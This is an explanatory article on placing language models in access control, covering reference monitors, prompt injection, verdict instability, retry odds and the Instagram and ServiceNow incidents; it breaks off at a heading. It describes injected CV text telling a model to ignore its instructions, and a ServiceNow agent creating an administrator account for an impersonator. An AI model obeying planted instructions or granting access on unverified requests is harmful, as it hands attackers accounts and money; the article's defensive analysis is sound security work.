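# Language models in authentication and authorisation: security risks and engineering practice

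## How access control works and where a language model can enter it

Access control determines who may use a computer system and what they may do with it. It consists of authentication, which establishes that someone is who they claim to be, and authorisation, which decides whether that person may take a given action on a given resource, such as reading a file or refunding an order. Conventional applications do both with ordinary program code, which gives the same answer for the same input. Many applications now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, for parts of this work. A model may question a customer who has lost a password, write the rules that determine which employee can open which folder, or instruct another program to move money. The risks depend largely on which part the model handles, and the parts are easiest to see in an application without a model.

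### The path of one request

A customer of an invented online shop wants a $60 refund for a kettle that arrived broken. On the shop's ordinary website, she enters her email address to identify the account she claims is hers, then her password, which the shop checks against its records. RAND's *Access Controls*, a page in the research institute's guide to AI security, calls these steps identification and authentication, and puts authorisation after them.

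Login starts a session so that the customer doesn't have to enter her password with every request. Sessions also help security, because people who have to present credentials continually find workarounds that defeat the purpose, according to *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The shop's server generates a random secret of at least 64 bits and gives it to her browser, usually in a cookie, and the browser sends it back with every later request. The session ends after a fixed period, or earlier if she is inactive for a while. Until then, the server accepts the secret without checking again who is using it. A thief who copies an ordinary session cookie can therefore act as the customer until it expires.

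She then asks for the refund. The shop must decide whether this account may have $60 back on this order (authorisation), pay or decline accordingly (enforcement), and record who asked, for what, and the result (the log). The access path is the whole chain from her first keystroke to the protected resource, here the shop's money. It also includes account recovery, because someone who can reset the password doesn't need to know it.

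Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, pictures authorisation as a guard at the door in a wall around each object. Current designs split the guard's work between two components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow or deny a request, and the policy enforcement point, which every request must pass through, carries out that decision. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues note in NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014) that the two can run in separate places, so one central decision service can serve a whole organisation.

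The decision point works from attributes and rules. Attributes are facts in the form of a name and a value. Some describe the person asking (customer = 4471), some the object (order 90312: owner = 4471, paid = $60), and some the circumstances, such as the time of day. A policy information point fetches them from wherever the shop keeps them. The rules come from a policy administration point, the tool in which staff write, test and store them. The shop's refund rule might read:

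`allow refund if order.owner = session.customer and amount ≤ order.paid and amount ≤ $200`

The kettle purchase meets all three conditions, so the decision point returns allow and the enforcement point lets the payment through. Older schemes fit the same model. With an access control list, the decision depends on identity alone, and with role-based control it depends on role.

Hu and colleagues also caution that a rule like this one usually begins as a sentence a manager wrote ("we refund faulty goods promptly"), and that such sentences can be too ambiguous for a machine to enforce until somebody translates them. They add that a system that decides by attributes can lose track of who did what, so the log has to tie each decision to a particular user.

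### The classical requirements

The requirements for such a check date from the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, found that no available system could let them do so securely. The panel worried most about a hostile user with a legitimate account who can run his own programs. It proposed the concept of a reference monitor, in which a mechanism checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody has grounds for certifying that it works. The panel thought break-in exercises could not replace this analysis and testing,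 because a team that fails to get in leaves the security of the system unknown.

Anderson applied the test to the HIS 635 computer and its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the check also failed the test, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely, and several penetration exercises had already succeeded against it. The panel concluded that if designers suspend the check for some program, that program becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The concept also assumes that the system has identified every user correctly, so even a perfect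 check protects very little if the login is weak.

Saltzer and Schroeder drew eight design principles from experience. Complete mediation, which they call the primary underpinning of protection, means that the system checks every access to every resource. They apply it to recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and say it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also distrust designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Another of the principles, least privilege, gives each program only the permissions its task needs, which limits the damage when something goes wrong.

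They favour fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless a rule grants it, because people are more likely to notice the resulting mistakes. An error in a mechanism that grants access tends to lock out a legitimate user, so the shop hears about it quickly, whereas an error in one that blocks access tends to let somebody in and may go unnoticed in normal use. They offered their principles as warnings, so a violation is a reason to examine a design more closely, not to reject it outright. The advice has lasted, and RAND passes on much the same list from OWASP, a web-security organisation, including denial by default and a permission check on every request.

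A system can check every access and still allow one it should refuse. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Engineers gave the compiler permission to write to files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and allowed the write, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

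The operating system had checked the access and correctly allowed it under its own rules. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own special permission, and being unable to specify which one it was using for each file. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority has induced to act for them. Teaching the compiler to reject certain file names seemed hopeless, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were proper. Tymshare's engineers added a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify a file and permit its use. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, but could not give it one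 for the billing file without having rights to that file.

### Language models, tool calls and prompt injection

A language model is a program trained to continue text. It works in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for any text so far it computes a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) is the opening "The capital of Germany is", after which the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" a smaller one still. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

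P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program generates text by picking one token, appending it and running the model again on the result. It can draw each token at random according to the probabilities, as *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) describes, so the same question can get a different answer each time it is asked. Or it can pick the most likely token each time, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Either way, "yes, this customer may have the refund" is a probable continuation of the preceding text. It is not guaranteed to agree with the refund rule, so a model does not meet Anderson's requirements.

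A model on its own only produces text. An assistant is an application built round a model that talks to users and can also act through tool calls, which are structured requests that the model writes and other software carries out. Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, describes the loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, for instance `refund(order = 90312, amount = 60)`. The application's code runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then asks for another tool or writes its final answer. An assistant that takes many such steps by itself is an agent. According to the documentation, the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary code (the application's or, for some tools, Anthropic's) always carries out the request, and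 that code can check the request first.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model treats as an instruction, although the text's author has no right to instruct it. David C's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The attack is indirect because the candidate never interacts with the system directly and only writes text that it later reads.

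Web developers can stop SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, because a database engine can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of tokens and predicts what comes next from all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete cure and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues this from how models work, and nobody has proved it. Even without proof, it is sensible to design systems as he suggests, on the assumption that an attacker has direct access to any tool the model can call.

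### Where a model can sit in the shop

Suppose the shop now adds a support assistant. In a chat window it can read a customer's orders, refund up to $200 and change the email address on an account. The address change looks like the dullest of these powers and is probably the most dangerous, since the shop sends password-reset links to that address and whoever controls it can take the account. The customer's message goes to the application and on to the model, the model writes a tool call, the enforcement point stops it or forwards it to the order system, and the log records the result. A model can sit at any of these places on or beside that path:

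| Placement | What the model does in the shop | Relation to the check |
|---|---|---|
| Checking identity | Questions a customer who has lost her password and judges whether the account is hers | Replaces the login check |
| Holding credentials | Works with an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use the order system within stated limits | Sets the authority with which requests arrive |
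| Drafting policy | Turns a manager's sentence about refunds into a rule | Writes what the decision point will apply |
| Choosing tool calls | Turns "my kettle came broken" into a refund request | Comes before the check |
| Reading documents | Consults emails, order notes and the returns policy | Comes before the check and admits strangers' text |
| Returning the decision | Answers allow or deny when a refund request arrives | Replaces the decision point |
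| Approving actions | Reviews an address change before it goes ahead | Adds a second check or stands in for a human one |

NIST warns that an access token can remain valid long after the customer has left, and that a service must not treat the token alone as a sign that she is present. If the shop gives the assistant one token that gives access to every customer's orders, the assistant is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler.

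A fraudulent refund request shows how much the model's position matters. An attacker plants an instruction in something a shop's assistant reads, and the model generates a tool call to refund another customer's order. In one version of the shop, the call goes to an enforcement point that takes the customer number from the login session and ignores any identity the model supplied. The enforcement point then has the decision point apply the refund rule. Although the attacker has fooled the model, the request fails because the order doesn't belong to the customer who is logged in.

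In another version, the developers put the rule in the model's instructions ("refund only the customer's own orders, up to $200") and the refund tool pays whatever the model requests. The model has replaced the enforcement point, so anyone who fools it can get a refund the rule forbids. Having the model return a formal allow or deny is hardly safer, because the enforcement code is still there but carries out whatever the model answers. By Anderson's reasoning, such a model is part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard as the rest of it.

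A model placed before the enforcement point can still do harm. If the planted text leads it to change the logged-in customer's email address, the rule allows the change because the account is hers, and the attacker can then reset her password. Every check passes, as in the compiler example. To prevent this, the shop needs evidence that the customer asked for the change, which a rule about who may change an address does not provide.

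## Deciding what a model's output may count for

The shop's refund rule gives the same answer whenever the order, customer and amount are the same, and a developer can read the rule to see why. A language model's answer to the same question is sampled from a probability distribution that depends partly on text written by the person asking. Before the developers put a model anywhere in the access path, they need to decide which actions its output may trigger.

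Suppose a shop has a model allow or deny each refund. The model can meet one of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, that the system always invoke the check, because this depends on the code around the model. That code has to send every refund through the model and fail closed, which means refusing access when a component breaks, times out or gives an unreadable answer. Such failures are routine. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, and requests to a retired model return an error. If the shop uses that model and its code pays unless the model denies the refund, refunds go unchecked from that day on. The other two requirements, complete analysis and resistance to tampering, are much harder to meet.

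### A rule that nobody can read

Testers can cover the refund rule thoroughly by checking the eight combinations of its three true-or-false conditions, plus a few amounts at or near the limit ($199.99, $200 and $200.01). A model contains no such rule that anyone can inspect. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights are not instructions, but an open model such as Qwen3-235B has about 235 billion of them, about a million times the number of instructions that Anderson's panel thought too many to analyse. No single weight represents "refund only the customer's own orders". Researchers can trace some of a model's internal workings, but nobody can yet work out from the weights which requests it would approve.

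Testing from outside doesn't fill the gap. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token messages, far too many to test. Anderson complained that the results of break-in exercises depended heavily on the team's skill, and that repairing the flaws a team found gave no assurance that it had found them all. Both complaints apply to testing a model with adversarial prompts. The same prompt can also give a different result the next time, a problem Anderson's teams mostly didn't face.

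### Why the same request gets different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Identical requests often get different answers even at a temperature of zero, where the program always takes the most likely token. Anthropic warns developers of this in *Method*, its Ruby library's reference page for the setting. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two older OpenAI models changed their verdicts when they judged the same question repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts still varied on 7 of 29 questions.

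*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, and the 3.4 is lost. A server handles many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied.

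The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 responses were the same. The fix slows the model down. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster version of the fix and 26 seconds without it.

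An organisation that runs its own model could adopt this fix, but one that rents a model generally can't, and may not be able to set the temperature either. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated October 21, 2026. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, accepts no custom temperature. The model also doesn't report token probabilities, so the organisation can't use them to check whether "allow" was much more likely than the alternatives or only slightly more likely.

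An average refusal rate can hide this instability. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 876 harmful requests, each under 20 configurations of random seed and temperature. The model refused 83% of the time overall, but its decision changed at least once for 32% of the requests (27% when a different model classified the responses). An attacker can sometimes succeed against such a model just by asking again.

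The model can also change while the shop's code stays the same. Some model names are only pointers to a version that the provider can replace. OpenAI moved the name `chat-latest` to a new version in August, October and November 2026, and it recommends other models for production use. A model's behaviour can also change under a more specific name. On September 25, OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna processed images, kept both names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. If the shop had been using either model to judge photographs of broken kettles, the verdicts could have changed that day.

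Faults in the provider's servers can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025. One sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server, and after a routine load-balancing change, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than the average. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

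The shop's own edits to a model's instructions can also make it perform worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that in April 2026 the company added a line to the instructions of Claude Code, its programming assistant, limiting the length of answers. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company withdrew the line. A developer who rewords a deciding model's instructions, even to make it sound friendlier, should test the result as a new version of the check.

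If the shop removed all this variation, investigators could replay a disputed decision, and a test that passed today would pass tomorrow. These benefits would not make any decision correct. A model that wrongly approves a certain wording would approve it every time, so an attacker who found that wording, perhaps by practising on a private copy of the same model, could rely on it.

A fixed answer format doesn't make decisions correct either. OpenAI's Decisions API, released in October 2026, uses a model to turn text and images into typed answers, meaning values in a set format. The shop's code then doesn't have to interpret prose, but the model still computes the answer from whatever text it received.

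### Why a model has no parameterised query

Anderson's tamper-proofing requirement assumes that an attacker has to alter the mechanism to corrupt it. An attacker can corrupt a model by adding text, without changing the weights or the developer's instructions. David C distinguishes prompt injection from SQL injection, the similar attack on databases, by what happens to that text.

Imagine that the shop's website finds orders by pasting whatever the customer types into a database command:

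`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '...'`

A customer who types `' OR '1'='1` closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately, and the database never treats that text as part of the command. Whatever the customer types, the database can only compare it with email addresses, so the defence works even against attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

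A model's input has no such blank. Developers can mark which passages are data, but the marks are only more tokens for the model to read. David C discusses several defences, including software that detects injection attempts, training models to give priority to the developer's instructions, and marking data. He accepts that some of these make attacks harder, but says they all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways.

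David C's argument doesn't rule out that a well-trained model might resist nearly every attack, or that this would be enough, as it is for most software. He advises developers to reduce the risk, then ask whether the system can tolerate what remains. If it can't, he suggests they consider not using a model there. He puts more weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs.

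He also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection. Researchers described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many unprotected websites. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Developers now adding models to their applications are worse off in one respect, because they have no equivalent of the parameterised query to switch to later.

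### The arithmetic of retries

How much risk remains depends heavily on how often an attacker can try. Let p be the probability of a false approval, meaning that the model allows a request it should have refused. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| False-approval probability per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
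|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An attacker who can make 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting past a model that is right 99.9% of the time. To keep that chance at about 1%, the shop could allow only ten attempts. It would have to count them across accounts, because an attacker who makes one attempt on each of 1,000 accounts has the same 63% chance of getting into at least one. The shop also has to estimate p, the chance of a false approval on each attempt, from tests, and a test with no false approvals only puts an upper limit on it.

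The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but an attacker's attempts need not be. Suppose 1% of possible wordings succeed one time in ten and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but an attacker who finds one of the wordings that work has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once by repeating it ten times. Finding one takes trial and error, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Repeating a request doesn't help an attacker exploit an ordinary bug in the refund rule, because the same request under the same conditions always gives the same result. Once a developer has fixed the bug, a test can confirm that it stays fixed.

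*The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests handling unstable verdicts by asking the model several times and taking a majority vote. This works for occasional errors. If independent runs each approve a bad request 10% of the time, at least two out of three will approve it 2.8% of the time. But a request worded so that it fools the model 60% of the time passes the same vote 65% of the time, so voting slightly helps an attacker who has found such a wording.

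### Two filters

A popular remedy is to add a second filter. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, it is tempting to multiply and conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

The second factor equals 10% only if B catches the attacks that A missed as often as it catches attacks in general. If B misses the same attacks as A, 10% still get through.

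Two filters can miss the same attacks more often than multiplying their miss rates would suggest, even if they aren't copies of each other. Suppose 80% of attacks are crude and both filters catch all of them. The other 20% are subtle, and each filter independently misses half of those. Each filter then misses 10% of all attacks, and multiplying the two rates gives 1%. But both filters miss a quarter of the subtle attacks, which is 5% of the total, and an attacker who sends only subtle attacks succeeds 25% of the time. The same attacks will probably be hard to detect for two models trained on much the same text, or for one model with two sets of instructions, and an attacker can write each message to get past both filters.

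Pairing a model with an ordinary rule about who owns the order gives stronger protection than the model alone, because the wording of a chat message can't change the owner on record.

### Fingerprints, fraud scores and clerks

A false-approval rate above zero doesn't by itself disqualify a model as a check. Shops and banks already rely on checks that make mistakes. Fingerprint readers occasionally accept a stranger, fraud scores clear some stolen cards, and clerks are sometimes deceived. Repeated attempts make a false approval more likely with fingerprint readers as well as models, which is one reason phones ask for a passcode after a few failed attempts.

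An attacker can write instructions into a language model's input, but can't use a finger to instruct a fingerprint reader to lower its matching threshold. The reader only computes how similar an image is to a stored one, so testers can define the attacks fairly narrowly (strangers' fingers, casts made from a given material) and count how many succeed. A new casting method may make their figure obsolete, but somebody has to develop it and make the casts. A new attack on a model may need only a new paragraph of text, so a success rate measured on last year's attacks is weak evidence about this year's.

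Conventional fraud scores are somewhere in between. Thieves learn to get good scores by keeping their purchases small and ordinary, but an instruction in a gift message can't change a score computed from amounts, addresses and purchase history. The shop can also see the score and adjust the threshold, and an expired card remains invalid whatever the score.

Clerks are the hardest case because they also take free text from strangers, and fraudsters talk them into things. A model may well do better than a tired clerk. However, a clerk handles a few calls an hour, might recognise yesterday's voice and can mention an odd caller to a colleague. An assistant can hold thousands of chats at once, with no record of earlier failed attempts unless developers supply one. Every copy also has the same weaknesses, so a message that works in one chat will probably work in many. A sensible employer doesn't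 rely on a clerk's judgement alone, and sets the till to reject any refund above the clerk's limit, whatever the caller says. The comparison with clerks therefore supports using a fallible model to make decisions, but only within limits that ordinary code enforces.

### Four roles for the output

What a wrong answer can do depends on what the surrounding code does with it. There are four basic possibilities:

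| Role | Example in the shop | What the code does | Result if an attacker controls the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Finds the order number in a long complaint | Treats it like text typed into a form | The code looks up the wrong order, then checks who owns it |
| Propose | Writes a request for a $60 refund | Submits the request to the decision point | Any action the rules allow in that session |
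| Add refusals only | Flags a refund as suspicious | Refuses if either the rule or the model refuses | No extra protection, or refusals of honest customers |
| Grant | Decides that a caller owns an account | Acts on the model's answer alone | Everything the model has power to grant |

A model can go from gathering information to granting without anyone deciding that it should. If the developers add "and the item is faulty" to the refund rule and let the model decide that from a photograph, the model is now granting for that one condition. This may be acceptable, because the other conditions still apply and, at worst, customers get money back on their own orders, up to $200 each. But the developers should work out that worst case by assuming that an attacker chooses the model's answer.

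The same exercise shows when it is tolerable to let a model grant requests outright. If the model can issue $5 vouchers and ordinary code caps the total at $500 a day, the shop can lose at most $500 a day to an attacker who fools the model every time, whatever the value of p. A cap like this can't limit the damage from changing an account's email address. One false approval can hand over the whole account, so this is a bad decision to leave to a model, however well it does in tests.

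The advantage of the refusal-only role is that the model cannot cause the code to allow a request that the ordinary rule would refuse. Let R be the set of requests that the ordinary rule allows and M the set that the model lets pass. The code allows a request only if it is in both sets, so the allowed set is R ∩ M, which contains nothing outside R. An attacker who tricks the model into passing everything still faces the ordinary rule, as if the shop had never added the model.

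The guarantee is only as good as R, and developers can undermine it. If they raise the refund limit from $200 to $1,000 because "the model checks for fraud now", it is in effect the model that grants refunds between those amounts. The proof also covers only one request at a time. If a customer asks to log out every device after a theft and the model refuses, the thief stays logged in, so requests to revoke access should bypass the model.

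A refusal-only model will wrongly refuse some requests. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 refund requests are fraudulent, and the model catches 9 of them but also refuses 2% of the honest ones. It then turns away about 200 honest customers, and only about 4% of its refusals are correct. An attacker may also cause refusals on purpose, for example by planting text that makes the model reject every refund for a competitor's products. If the code fails closed, refunds also stop whenever the model is down. The shop can instead skip the model during an outage, because the ordinary rule still applies, but then anyone who can cause an outage can switch off the extra protection.

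False refusals may also affect some customers more than others. If a tenth of customers write in a second language and the model wrongly refuses 11% of their requests and 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate is still 2%. The shop will see the difference only if it measures the groups separately. Customers also need a way to appeal to a person, who should be able to overrule the model but not the refund rule. If that person could override the rule, an attacker could deliberately get a request refused to reach someone easier to persuade.

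## Checking identity and recovering accounts through a chatbot

A customer who has forgotten her password needs another way to prove who she is, and an attacker who never knew the password will try the same route. Account recovery therefore has to be about as hard for an attacker to get through as the login it replaces, even though the people using it no longer have the credentials to log in. Companies have begun to use chatbots for account recovery, and in 2026 attackers used one of these chatbots to take over thousands of Instagram accounts.

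### The Instagram takeovers

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, had reason to automate account recovery. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) said that getting back into a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with a ticketing system. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook (Meta, 2025), and it launched the assistant worldwide the following March (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords and update profile settings, at first only on Facebook. Meta had also begun offering it to some people in the US and Canada who were locked out of Facebook or Instagram. According to Meta's product page, it could also change contact information.

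A locked-out Instagram user could ask the recovery tool to email a password reset link. The link should go only to an address already on the account. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the system didn't check that the address the requester supplied matched. Anyone who supplied a different address received the link there and could set a new password. They could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from a phone.

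The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on April 17 and was discovered on May 31, or about 450 accounts a day. Meta's notices to users are dated June 19. SecurityWeek points out that the total is an upper bound, because some of the people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real owners. The start date is less certain, because people on Telegram were discussing the flaw as early as March, according to Quartz (2026).

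Reports differ on how well two-factor authentication worked. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Hijacked Instagram Accounts by Tricking Meta AI Support Chatbot* mentions victims who said the attack got past it. Meta says two-factor authentication blocked the login, and according to Krebs on Security, the attackers told their followers the same. This is probably right, since the attackers had no reason to protect Meta's reputation. But Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication, so its total would leave out any exceptions.

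On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again. It promised to add the missing address check before bringing the tool back, and to look for similar faults in its other recovery systems. A spokesman said on Monday, June 1, that the problem was fixed. On Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, though thieves could have taken some of them earlier.

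### Whether the attackers persuaded the model

The first reports, including 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, blamed the chatbot. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* described an assistant that treated whoever was chatting as the account's owner. Meta's letter, sent a few days later, said that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault was in "a separate code path" that failed to compare the addresses. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, included Meta's explanation but still wrote that hackers had tricked the chatbot.

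The public evidence doesn't show whether the model judged the attacker to be the owner or merely passed an address to faulty code. A video of the attack shows a request, a code arriving in the attacker's mailbox and a button for resetting the password, which would look the same in either case. Meta can read the code, but it also has a motive to blame an ordinary bug for a failure of its new AI product. I find Meta's explanation more plausible, because the attackers' request was so simple. Willison (2026) thinks the attack hardly counts as prompt injection, and blames Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process.

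If the attackers did persuade the model, then Meta had let it decide who owned an account. Better training might make the model harder to persuade, but Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, argues that nobody can block this whole class of tactics and that chatbots aren't trustworthy enough to make such decisions. The remedy is to stop using the model to decide who owns an account.

If Meta's explanation is right, a model that nobody could persuade would have given away the same accounts, because the requests for reset links looked like legitimate ones from locked-out users. The developers' mistake would then be in the code behind the tool, which they have to review as if the public could call it directly. Meta hasn't explained why the check was missing. Such gaps can appear when code relies on an older web page to offer only the addresses on file, and a new chat window then lets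 people type in any address.

An address check in the software that sends the link would have stopped the attack under either explanation, provided it used the addresses that were on the account before the conversation began. Krebs on Security describes the assistant adding the attacker's address to the account first, so a check against the current addresses would have found a match. The verification code that the attacker then read back to the assistant didn't help either, because it had been sent to the new address and proved only that the attacker could read mail there.

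### The ServiceNow flaw

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal work. Its chatbot can receive messages through outside programs such as Slack, so it has to check that the program is genuine and identify the employee who is writing. AppOmni, the security company whose researcher Aaron Costello found the flaw, says both checks failed. The outside program identified itself with a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer. The chatbot identified the employee by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could send messages as that administrator, without a password or second factor.

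AppOmni calls the risk from these two faults alone "relatively minimal". An impostor could write to human support staff in someone else's name, perhaps to trick them into creating an account, but couldn't see the replies. The AI agents behind the chatbot made the faults far more dangerous. One agent that came with the product could create records in any table of the customer's database, including the tables that list users and their roles. In Costello's demonstration, this agent created a new account and gave it the administrator role.

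Conventional mistakes gave the attacker access, but most of the damage he could do came through the agents. A plain instruction from Costello was enough, because the platform identified it to the agent as coming from an administrator. The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the same conversation, so Costello could confirm the changes himself. A company was exposed if the agent was active, even if it hadn't connected the agent to any chat channel.

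MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, gives a more cautious description, which ServiceNow supplied. It covers only impersonating a user and doing whatever that user is entitled to do. The entry rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability yet found. TechInformed considers the catalogue's wording the safer basis for judging exposure. The two descriptions are compatible, since an administrator is entitled to create other administrators.

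ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the powerful agent in October 2025, a week after AppOmni's report. It disclosed the flaw in January 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. AppOmni advises companies to switch off unused agents and to require a second factor before linking a conversation to an account. The second factor would have stopped the impersonation. Costello also told TechInformed that the conversation logs don't show whether a user was an impostor. A log of identity checks should therefore record the proof the person gave as well as the name the system accepted.

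### What NIST requires

NIST's digital identity guidelines, whose advice on sessions came up earlier, also cover recovery. NIST writes them for US government services, so a private shop doesn't have to follow them, but they are a good standard to borrow. In the volume on authentication, SP 800-63B-4, NIST recognises four kinds of recovery:

| Method | What the customer does | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
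| Saved recovery code | Enters a code that she received at sign-up and kept offline | At least 64 random bits; works once |
| Issued recovery code | Enters a code that the service sends to one of her recovery addresses | At least six random digits; expires |
| Recovery contact | Gets a code from a trusted person she named in advance | Much the same as for issued codes |
| Repeated identity proofing | Goes through the original identity checks again | Only for accounts that had such checks |

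A service may add its own recovery method, such as talking to a support agent, if it analyses the risk and documents it. But if the service never checked the customer's identity documents, as in the shop's case, recovery must include one of the first three methods. A chatbot may guide the customer to that step but can't replace it with a conversation.

The customer can choose which of her recovery addresses receives the code, but she can't add one during recovery, because the service must verify each address when she sets it up. Instagram's tool failed to enforce this rule. The service must also limit the number of guesses. Someone who makes ten different guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, however cleverly they word their messages. Ten attempts on a model that wrongly approves 0.1% of requests have about a 1 in 100 chance.

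Every recovery must also trigger a notification that explains how to dispute it. NIST requires services to support at least two notification addresses per account and to alert all of them, though postal addresses are usually exempt. This way, a thief who controls one mailbox can't easily hide the recovery from the owner.

NIST makes it easier to report a lost or stolen device than to recover an account, and asks for only one authentication factor for the report. It reasons that failing to cancel a compromised device usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. The same reasoning supports designing a model not to refuse requests to revoke access.

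The main volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, SP 800-63-4, became final in July 2025. It has a short section on AI and mentions chatbots that assist users. Organisations must document every use of AI in an identity system and disclose it to those who rely on the system. They must explain how they trained their models and on what data, how often they update them, and what their tests found. They must also assess the privacy risks. NIST recommends, but doesn't require, using its framework for managing AI risk.

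These rules don't cover which decisions a chatbot may make. Meta could have followed all of them and still missed the address check, so the recovery rules matter more to a developer. A company that rents its model may also struggle to describe the training data, because it knows only what the provider discloses.

A separate NIST rule on complaints requires human staff to be available to override the results of automated support. Instagram users who lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person. NIST also requires controls against fraud in the complaints process, since impostors can file complaints.

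### Scoring the risk of a login

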